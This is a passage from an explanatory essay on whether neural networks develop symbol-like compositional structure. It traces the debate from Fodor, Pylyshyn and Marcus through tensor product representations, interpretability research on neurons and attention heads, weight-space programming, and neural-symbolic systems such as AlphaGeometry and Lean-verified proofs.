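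Marcus points out that this answer is reasonable, since the examples fit both rules, but he objects that people generalize differently. He found the same problem with words. He trained a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a", which people tend to complete with "blicket". The network sometimes favoured "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes favoured no word strongly.

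More practice with the missing digit wasn't enough either. Marcus first trained a network to copy both even and odd numbers, then to reverse even numbers. It still couldn't reverse odd ones.

His explanation applies to networks that learn each weight separately, but designers can make several connections share a weight. Suppose a network computes every output digit as w times the matching input digit, with the same w in all ten places. It learns that w = 1 from the first nine digits of the even numbers, and then copies the tenth digit correctly. Transformers, for example, share weights across the positions in a text.

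Marcus correctly identified a limitation of the networks he tested, but it doesn't apply to networks in general. He suggested that an architecture that implements symbol manipulation might avoid it, and one could describe a shared weight as an operation that works on any value. But sharing weights is an ordinary way to build a network and doesn't require anyone to write a rule for copying.

### Binding words to roles with multiplication

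In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way for vectors to have parts. His tensor product representations use multiplication to attach each word to its role.

Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", because the order of addition makes no difference. This example leaves out "chase" because it plays the same role in both sentences.

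Now give each role a vector as well, such as (1, 1) for subject and (1, −1) for object. The tensor product multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. "Cats" as subject becomes

(1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2),

and "dogs" as object becomes

(3×1, 3×(−1), 1×1, 1×(−1)) = (3, −3, 1, −1).

Adding the bound words gives a different total for each sentence:

| Sentence | Sum of the nouns | Sum of the nouns bound to roles |
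|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The words can also be recovered. For the subject of the first sentence, multiplying each pair of numbers in (4, −2, 3, 1) by the subject's role vector, (1, 1), and adding within each pair gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the sum of the squares in the role vector, gives (1, 2), which is "cats". Doing the same with (1, −1) gives (3, 1), which is "dogs". This method works because the two role vectors are at right angles. A more general version recovers the words exactly whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

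This answers much of the fourth premise. "Cats" has the same vector whether it is the subject or the object, so the two sentences do share parts. A vocabulary of 1,000 words and 20 roles needs 1,020 vectors, while a separate vector for every pairing would take 20,000. Roles such as "object of the second clause" can distinguish Mary from Sally in the sentence about loving and hating.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that these aren't real parts. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "Mary" is on the page. In (4, −2, 3, 1), the numbers for "cats" don't appear separately, and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's proposal among several that supposedly met the 1988 challenge, and says it was generally unclear whether they did.

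Smolensky had shown how to design a network that binds parts into structures, but not that a network would learn to do so. He thought networks might learn this one day, though the training methods of 1990 seemed too weak.

### SCAN and later tests

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested newer networks with an artificial language called SCAN. The network reads a command and writes a series of actions. "Jump twice" should produce JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" should produce a left turn followed by WALK. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of about 21,000 commands, their best network got 99.8% of the rest right.

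Lake and Baroni then removed every training command containing "jump" except the single word "jump". The networks could still learn what "twice" means from "walk twice" and "run twice", but the best one got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When they instead removed the combinations with "turn left", accuracy was about 90%. The difference fits Marcus's explanation. The left-turn action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so during training the networks produced it in many positions, but produced JUMP only by itself.

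Lake and Baroni largely fixed this problem in 2023 by changing the training rather than the kind of network. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words changed from one task to the next. Each task came with a few worked examples and a new command to interpret. Memorizing that "jump" means JUMP didn't help, because the next task could give the word a different meaning. The network had to learn to take a word's meaning from the examples and use it in a new combination.

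After this training, called meta-learning, the network's error rate on the "jump" test was below 1%. In a similar test with invented words, people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well. But it got every answer wrong on another SCAN test, in which the correct series of actions is longer than any in training.

Language models can also handle the longer commands. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a model examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and translate them one at a time. It then got 99.7% of the long commands right, compared with about 16% when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

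SCAN is therefore no longer a hard test, though the newer result doesn't fully answer the original question. A language model has read "jump" in all kinds of sentences, so researchers can't easily test it on the word in a position it hasn't seen before. A high score also doesn't show how the model represents the command.

### Replacing a representation with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, examined whether trained networks bind parts in the way that Smolensky, a co-author, had proposed. They tried to write a formula for a whole vector rather than use a probe to read single facts from it.

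Their simplest example is a network that reverses lists of letters. Its first half turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its second half turns that vector into Z M Q. The method, called DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Choose a set of roles, such as each letter's position in the list.
2. Give every letter and every role a vector of 20 numbers, and adjust these vectors, W and b until the formula W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b matches the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Here fᵢ is a letter, rᵢ is its role and ⊗ is the tensor product. W turns the 400 numbers of the sum into 64, and b is a constant.
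3. Put the formula's vector into the second half of the network in place of the real one, and check whether the output for new lists is still entirely correct.

The formula is quite restrictive. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the vectors must obey

QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ,

because everything else cancels out. Nothing in an ordinary network's design forces its vectors to behave like this.

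McCoy and colleagues trained networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, with ten training runs for each combination of design and task. The best roles combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right. With these roles, average accuracy was 0.973 for the worst combination and above 0.99 for the other eleven.

A null comparison gave every letter the same role, which amounts to adding the letters without recording their order. This worked poorly for all three tasks. It worked much better for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. So the method doesn't find order in every network regardless of the task.

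They also tried defining a letter's role by its two neighbours, much like the triples in the past-tense network of 1986. That gave the formula 729 roles, compared with 21 for the two-sided positions, but the results were worse. The success of the two-sided positions therefore can't be due only to having more numbers to adjust.

### From letters to language models

McCoy and colleagues next studied seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-2 XL. A language model has a vector for each token in each layer, so they looked at the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, where information about the whole sentence might collect. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then gave this network vectors from the formula instead.

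For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", a formula with the roles of subject, verb and object worked perfectly in all seven models. For more complicated sentences, positions in the word order worked better than grammatical roles. This second result is weaker evidence that the full stop encodes grammar, since a numbered list of words also has positions. The experiment also used a new network to do the reconstructing, so it doesn't show that the language models themselves use the structure.

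The researchers therefore chose one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, and gave it six tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out problems such as 7 + −6 × 3 |
| Syllogisms | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises |
| Code | Predict the result of a short Python program |
| Passive | Turn an active sentence into a passive one |
| Tense | Put a past-tense sentence into the present |
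| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes-or-no question |

The model got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passive sentences, and more than 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks. McCoy and colleagues then replaced the model's vectors for each problem in all 25 layers, leaving only the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged.

The most successful formula assumed that each word's vector holds that word and all the words before it, with roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter of list x". With this formula, the model's accuracy stayed close to normal on every task, falling most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points.

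The formula replaces the model's representation of the problem, but the model still has to work out the answer. In arithmetic, for instance, it must multiply and add, perhaps with the circles and heuristics that other researchers have found. This experiment is about how the model represents the numbers and their positions before it answers.

### Moving an adjective

If a vector is a sum of bound words, it should be possible to subtract one and add another. McCoy and colleagues did this with the problem −2 + 3 × −4, subtracting the formula's vector for 3 in the second position and adding its vector for 8. This edit changes the correct answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

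Changing a word's role is a harder test. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. The model then behaved as if its input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89.2% for prepositional phrases, which require changes to several words. The average success rate across all 31 types of edit was 90.3%, with 100 trials of each type.

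These edits weaken Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. "Polite" has no separate place in the vector, and removing it changes every number. Yet the model's answer changes as it should if "polite" were a part that someone had moved, so "polite" affects what the model does, whether or not it counts as a real part.

Could the edits simply be changing the word order? McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as:

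- "The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" so that it describes "librarian" changes it from the fifth word to the eighth. In the first sentence, it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, while in the second it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other.

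For this pair in the tense task, each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The results were less clear for sentences with relative clauses such as "who the professor stops". When the adjective moved backwards in such sentences, the right edits worked at least 98% of the time, but the wrong ones also worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other. So the model represents grammatical roles, but in some sentences it doesn't fully separate them from word order.

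### Pairings the formula has never met

A good fit doesn't by itself prove that a network binds reusable parts. The formula has enough adjustable numbers to learn a separate code for each pairing, such as "cats as subject", the solution Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings while fitting the formula. The fitting data might include C in many positions, but never in third place. If the network has its own arbitrary code for "C in third place", the formula can't predict that code from the other pairings.

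They compared the results with a generous estimate of what guessing could achieve. Suppose a list contains three unseen pairings. Even if the formula places all the other letters correctly and identifies the three missing ones, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange them in the empty places, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

The formula did clearly better than this for almost all the small networks and for the language models' full stops, except in some of the models' earliest layers. It also did better on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. On the examples the researchers used to tune the method, each of which had two unseen pairings, accuracy was 94% for syllogisms and close to 100% for code and the three grammar tasks. For arithmetic it was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so this test gives no good evidence that the model binds numbers to positions in a reusable way.

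The test often worked only with a penalty for using more numbers in the formula than it needs. In three of the language models, the penalty raised accuracy on unseen pairings from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The penalty does not seem to force this result, because when the researchers built a network with a random, unrelated code for every pairing, the formula failed completely on its unseen pairings, as it should.

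The researchers withheld these pairings only from the formula, while the networks' training data included them. The test therefore shows that the networks encode familiar pairings systematically, but not that they can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks have often done badly with new pairings. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

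An older program, word2vec, suggests how both findings could be true. It gives each word its own vector, which starts out random. After training, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen". If "queen" never appeared in the training text, its vector would never have moved to the right place, however well organized the other vectors were. A network may likewise develop an orderly code for the combinations it is trained on and have no useful representation of the others. If so, it isn't systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, even though its representations have parts.

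### A victory for symbols?

DISCOVER also depends on researchers to suggest the roles. They can make good guesses in arithmetic and grammar, but ordinary conversation has no obvious list of roles. Even a successful formula can contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. If a network records only positions from the left, a formula with positions from both ends will fit it equally well. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the general claim that networks bind parts to roles than to any particular list of roles.

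McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them, and they don't think their results prove Fodor and Pylyshyn right. One of their reasons is that the edits to GPT-OSS succeeded only 90.3% of the time. This is weak evidence, because an edit could also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or the formula didn't fit well enough.

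Their other reason is better. When the separate network reconstructed complicated sentences from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it got 71% right using the model's real vectors and 96% right using the formula's, even though it had trained only on the real ones. The formula receives the sentence's words and their positions, so it can restore information that the real vector has blurred or lost. But the separate network could use the formula's cleaner vectors only because the real ones follow roughly the same pattern.

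In sentences with relative clauses, an edit to the wrong grammatical role in GPT-OSS sometimes produced the right sentence when the word order matched. This would never happen in a true symbol system, and a description of the model purely in terms of grammatical symbols would fail to predict it. At least in these cases, the network is more than the hardware for a symbol system, because explaining its behaviour requires some facts about its vectors.

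Still, the symbolic tradition's view of structure has held up well. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that systematic thought needs representations with reusable parts, and networks developed something close to such parts without being designed to have them. The connectionists were right that training could produce this structure. Marcus would probably call such a network a hybrid.

The results are much weaker evidence about whether children are born with symbols. Language models are trained on far more language than any child hears, and people who already had a grammar wrote most of it. McCoy and colleagues cite *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) for the possibility that networks develop symbolic structure only because symbolic systems produced their training data.

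Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a symbol system needs both structured representations and operations that respond to their structure. One such operation infers "Mary went to the store" from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" because of the first sentence's form. McCoy and colleagues don't explain how a network builds its bound vectors or what it does with them afterwards, and they don't claim that it literally computes tensor products. Researchers who try to replace a network's attention components with short programs are studying the network's operations more directly.

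## How much of a network can be rewritten as readable rules

Formulas that bind words to roles describe how a language model represents a problem, but not the operations it then performs on that representation. Rewriting a whole network as rules means describing those operations too, including the ones that make no obvious sense. The rules should be short enough to read, and the network should still work when the rules replace its parts.

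### Programs for attention heads

A transformer's attention mechanism consists of many attention heads. For each token, a head gives that token and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and copies in information from each in proportion to its weight.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to write a Python program for every attention head in several language models. They recorded the heads' attention weights on simple stories, gave summaries of these records to another language model, and asked it to write code that computes the same weights from the text alone. The library of programs cost about $150 to produce.

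They scored each program by its overlap with the real head. Suppose that at the last word of "Lily saw the dog", a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "the" and 0.2 to "Lily". A program that always picks the previous word gives 1 to "the" and 0 to "Lily". The smaller shares for each word add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

Fewer than 1,000 programs imitated the 1,520 attention heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, with a median overlap of up to 70%. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program written for a different head. The programs therefore seem to capture common patterns better than the peculiarities of individual heads. One very common pattern is to attend mostly to the first token of the text.

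Hayes and colleagues then replaced some of the models' heads with programs and measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% in the best case, which would take it from 10 to 11.6. Replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs for the wrong kind of pattern raised it by more than 1,000%.

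But this was the easiest quarter, because the researchers started with the heads that matched best. In TinyLlama, switching those heads off did no more damage than replacing them with programs. The results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs reproduce some of what the heads do, because switching heads off did more damage than replacing them at every level tested. Scores on multiple-choice tests held up when programs replaced 30–40% of the heads, but in GPT-2, deleting the same heads gave almost the same scores until about half were gone.

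A program also replaces only the part of a head that determines which tokens it reads. Trained weights still determine what the head copies from those tokens. Even perfect programs for all of GPT-2's heads would replace only about a sixth of the weights in its layers. Two-thirds of those weights belong to the ordinary units, or neurons.

### Superposition

Neurons have a reputation for being unreadable. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a direction across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

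Two numbers can hold three concepts in this way, for example with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. Multiplying a concept's direction by the network's state, number by number, and adding the results gives the reading for that concept. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative readings with zero leaves only the first. If the first two are present, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads only 0.5. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But neither number has a single meaning. The second number, for example, rises for the second concept and falls for the third.

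Researchers have tried to separate such mixtures by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the neurons' activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at once. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems.

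### Are neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was mostly a misreading. He had helped find the circuit that first illustrated it, in which an image network seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now points out that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out.

Cammarata also trained versions of the same image network with newer design features. With the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the new version, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions also kept unrelated concepts separate. They had one neuron for cars in general, where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car.

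For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated project he started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

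Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that benefits if networks turn out to be readable. He also says the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. This history is plausible, but with enough imagination someone could link almost any two phrases this way.

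A stricter test is whether a neuron's description can be used to predict its activity. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons to a second language model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description. For strong activity, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

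They also found that few neurons matter at any one moment. The model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in those subnetworks raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) checked 23 models using the same 2.9% limit in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job, which the group plans to test next. But it means people have more to read in larger models, even if every neuron has a clear label.

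Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running total that every layer reads and adds to, where the need for compression is greater than in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons and the older account could still be partly right.

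### Labels and rules

A label usually describes when a neuron is active, but a rule also has to describe what happens as a result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the score of "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, so the two contexts seem unrelated until someone examines the neuron's effect.

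Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, which supports Cammarata's view. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so one neuron's label rarely explains the model's answer.

The same internal signal can also have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one list of numbers that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its internal state at four different strengths. A label for that signal would need to specify the strength, and even then it might not apply when other signals are present.

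Labels also don't explain how neurons work together. Suppose one neuron detects that the first number in a sum is even, and another detects that the second is even. Both labels can be correct whether or not the network combines the neurons' outputs to work out if the total is even. To find out, a researcher has to trace the connections and intervene on them.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a rule. It identifies six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are always active, while switching off all the others in those layers, gave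 only 0.053. The researchers know which neurons matter for this one regularity and what they do, though the rest of the model still selects a suitable word.

### Writing the weights directly

People can also start with rules and turn them into a network. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of small game-playing networks, without gradient descent or practice games. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, compares their average scores with those of networks trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method for 500 million steps:

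| Game | Written network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

For Breakout, Astra worked out that it could calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there, and then expressed this simple procedure in weights. Maier calls this a real ability but says it isn't evidence that the model understands weights produced by training. He also notes that the researchers didn't compare the networks with the same procedure written as ordinary code.

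Astra could also read some trained networks. Given about 17,000 raw weights from each of four small networks, it correctly named the games they had learned. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) shows that this was easier than it sounds, because the inputs came with labels such as "agent" and a simple heat map of the first layer's weights shows Breakout's paddle as a line along the bottom. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) adds that every experiment on a real language model used Python programs to analyse the weights.

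Written networks work best where someone already knows an algorithm. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write transformers for 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication, and all 26 runs reached 100% on new examples. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one network repeatedly replaces A and B with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, 6 and 12, 6 and 6, and finally 0 and 6, so the answer is 6. Each step needs only three units, because

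|A − B| = max(0, A − B) + max(0, B − A), and

min(A, B) = max(0, A) − max(0, A − B).

A fresh copy of Claude rebuilt each algorithmic network with perfect accuracy from a description of at most 200 words, so compact rules can fully describe these networks, at least for the range of inputs tested.

The written networks did less well on language tasks. They performed respectably on three of the four but failed to recognize paraphrases. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive used 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule that reverses positive evidence after a word like "not". *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 of these language networks and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero. It attributes this to the model first finding a symbolic solution and then translating it into weights.

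In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. All three runs started with line detectors and hand-drawn templates, and two added detectors for loops and corners. After 50 attempts, with feedback and measurements, the networks scored between 88.3% and 91.3% on new images. Ordinary training reaches about the same accuracy after 50 steps, which is very early in training. Toumbourou found that the designs resembled the hand-crafted systems that Yann LeCun described in 1998, and saw something similar in a network that Astra wrote for Go.

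These results show that a network's weights can express readable rules, which few people on either side would dispute. They are weaker evidence about what training produces. The written networks have the same trouble with language that expert systems had, because nobody knows a complete set of rules for it.

### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues tested whether training produces orderly networks. They studied small networks that each draw one picture, taking a position on the canvas as input and giving the colour there as output. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program made variations of the networks behind them. They trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

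The Picbreeder network and the trained network produced almost the same image of a skull, but they were very different internally. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open or close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact, whereas changing single weights in the trained network mostly distorted the image in ways that had no clear meaning.

A face is symmetrical, so an orderly network can draw both eyes using one calculation of the distance from the centre line. A fractured network draws each eye with separate units. Both can produce a perfect picture, but only the orderly network has the single internal cause for the symmetry that Evans's criterion for having a rule requires.

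This is good evidence that correct outputs don't guarantee an orderly mechanism. It is weaker evidence about large language models, to which Kumar and colleagues extend the finding only as a hypothesis. Each of their networks had to draw only one picture, without generalizing to others, so reusable parts would have given it little advantage in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the same 28 units help add ordinary numbers, months and hours.

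Cammarata and Kumar could both be right about the same network. Every unit could have a clear label, such as "edge of the left eye", even though the network has no rule that makes the eyes match. Othello-GPT may be a mild case of this. Short decision trees describe many of its units, but it uses different units to check the same rule in different directions.

### What a small remainder can contain

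An explanation that covers most of a network can still miss much of what makes it useful. Common words and simple grammar account for a large part of a language model's success at prediction, and they are probably the easiest things to write as rules. Later reductions in loss are smaller and take much more training. If, for illustration, loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, then making up for a 2.9% rise in loss takes about 1.8 times as much computation.

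Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activity with a reconstruction from the sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Explaining a whole network would require such replacements at many layers, and the errors could add up.

The share of weights that people can read is a poor measure too. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that filled tables with word statistics. The tables made up more than 97% of the finished model's stored data, and gradient descent trained the rest. The finished model's perplexity was 46.4, only 11% lower than the 52.1 of a model of matched size without tables.

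A very small part of a network can also determine whether the rest is useful. When Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics, it changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a set of 500 problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space less often, in 33% of answers instead of 93%, but added no mathematical ability. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, got the same improvement with a standard optimization method that changed only an eighth as many weights. So even if only 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B remain unexplained, they may account for more than 2–4% of what the model does.

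## Systems that combine networks with symbolic tools

A language model can use a rule that its weights don't contain. Suppose someone asks it for 4,729 × 8,316. It can answer at once, using whatever arithmetic its weights can do. It can write out the schoolbook method, so that each line needs only a small sum or product. Or it can write

```
print(4729 * 8316)
```

and send this to a Python interpreter, which returns 39,326,364. In that case programmers wrote the multiplication procedure, and the network only has to recognize that the question calls for multiplication and copy eight digits. The interpreter never forgets to carry, but if the network copies a 7 as a 1, it will compute the wrong product just as reliably.

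A correct answer is therefore some evidence about the arithmetic in the network's weights if the network answers directly, but if it uses the interpreter, a correct answer shows that it can pick a suitable tool and write a valid instruction.

Hybrid systems divide the work between a network and a symbolic tool. In chess and Go engines, a tree search explores the moves a network suggests. Mathematics suits this arrangement even better, because a computer can check every step of a proof.

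### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Trieu Trinh and colleagues described it in *Nature* in January 2024. It combines a small language model with a symbolic engine that uses hand-written rules. One such rule is that two triangles with three matching sides also have matching angles. The engine applies its rules to the known facts, adds the results to those facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new.

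Many olympiad problems can't be solved this way, because the proof needs a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. There are endless candidates, and the engine has no way to choose among them. The network's job is to suggest one. Take a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equally long, where the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

1. The engine works out what it can from AB = AC but doesn't reach the goal.
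2. The network reads the problem and suggests a new point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine adds the fact that BD = CD. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, since they share AD, so the angles at B and C are equal.
4. If the new point hadn't helped, the network would have suggested another.

A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, since every deduction comes from the engine.

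The researchers also used the engine to produce the network's training data. They generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. In a diagram with the points A, B, C and D, for example, a conclusion might mention only A, B and C although its proof uses D. This proof becomes a training example in which the right suggestion is to add D. About 9 million of the 100 million proofs they generated contained such extra points.

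On 30 olympiad problems, the results were:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with the network | 25 |

An average gold medallist would solve about 26. The network clearly learned something useful about where to put new points, without anyone having to write it down. But these problems didn't require what it had learned. In 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues solved 21 of the same problems without a network, by adding an algebraic method from the 1970s to this kind of engine. In 2025 a program called HAGeo, which adds points by hand-written heuristics, did better than the network and solved 28.

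### How a model works with Lean

AlphaGeometry's engine handles only one kind of geometry. Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant, can express almost any mathematics. Its library, Mathlib, holds a large collection of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

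```
theorem swap (X Y : Prop) (h : X ∧ Y) : Y ∧ X :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that for any two propositions X and Y, a proof h of "X and Y" establishes "Y and X". The second line proves this by returning the two halves of h in the opposite order. If it returned them in the original order, Lean would reject it for supplying a proof of X where the theorem requires a proof of Y. X and Y are variables, so the proof works for any propositions substituted for them.

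Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how AxiomProver uses Lean. Researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language. The model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. When Lean rejects a proof, the error message shows where it failed, so a model can revise that part. Developers can also use Lean during training by rewarding a network for proofs that pass, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof.

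Lean can't tell whether a statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem can be mistranslated into Lean as the claim that, for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any supposed proof. Accidentally making a statement too easy is more dangerous, because it can then have a valid proof that doesn't solve the real problem.

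### The mathematical results of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts without it because of a sign error. In around 38 of the papers with Lean code, the code didn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it covered every main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

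The most famous result came a month later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, implies a tight limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean.

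The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted long before, so nobody had to trust one written for this proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's version. Lean's logic checker had a bug earlier in the year, so the communities also ran several independently written checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

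Alpöge did much of the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

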